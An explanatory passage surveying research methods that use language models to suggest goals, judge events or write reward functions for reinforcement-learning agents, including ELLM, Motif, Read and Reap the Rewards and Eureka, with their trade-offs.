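IMAGINE's word swaps had produced impossible goals like "grow red lamp". ELLM, the method of Du and colleagues, instead prompts a language model to suggest goals based on a description of the agent's situation. The model has learned from its training text that lamps don't grow. Gao and colleagues explain that the agent's reward depends on how closely a description of what it has just done matches one of the suggestions. Something still has to describe the agent's situation and actions in words. Tam's group had avoided this by comparing images directly, but their method rewarded only novelty.

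*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to decide which events mattered. The model compared pairs of messages from NetHack and chose the more promising one in each. These choices were used to train a smaller reward network, so the agent didn't have to consult the language model while playing. L-NovelD would reward "That is a silly thing to zap" just for being new, but a language model can recognise it as a sign of a mistake. An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. But this method also depended on a game that describes its events in words.

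Language models can also turn game manuals into rewards. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, used one model to extract relevant passages from Atari manuals and another to judge from them whether touching an object was good or bad. The agent received an extra reward or penalty when it touched that object. Branavan's agent had needed the game's score to learn which sentences of the Civilization manual were useful, whereas these models could interpret a manual without that feedback. The system still had to recognise objects on the screen and detect when the agent touched them. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two approaches on the same game, or of ELLM and IMAGINE.

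*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward function with GPT-3. A user describes the desired behaviour or gives a few examples, and GPT-3 classifies what the agent did as fitting or not. In negotiation games, agents trained this way followed the user's wishes better than agents whose reward came from a model trained on labelled examples. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a language model and an older way of learning a reward.

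Negotiation suits this method because much of the behaviour is already in words. A robot's movements would first have to be turned into text or images that the model can interpret. Yu and colleagues point out that a judge like this needs many queries during training, because the language model has to assess each new attempt. Eureka's language model instead writes the code for a reward function once, and the simulator can then run it millions of times without querying the model again.
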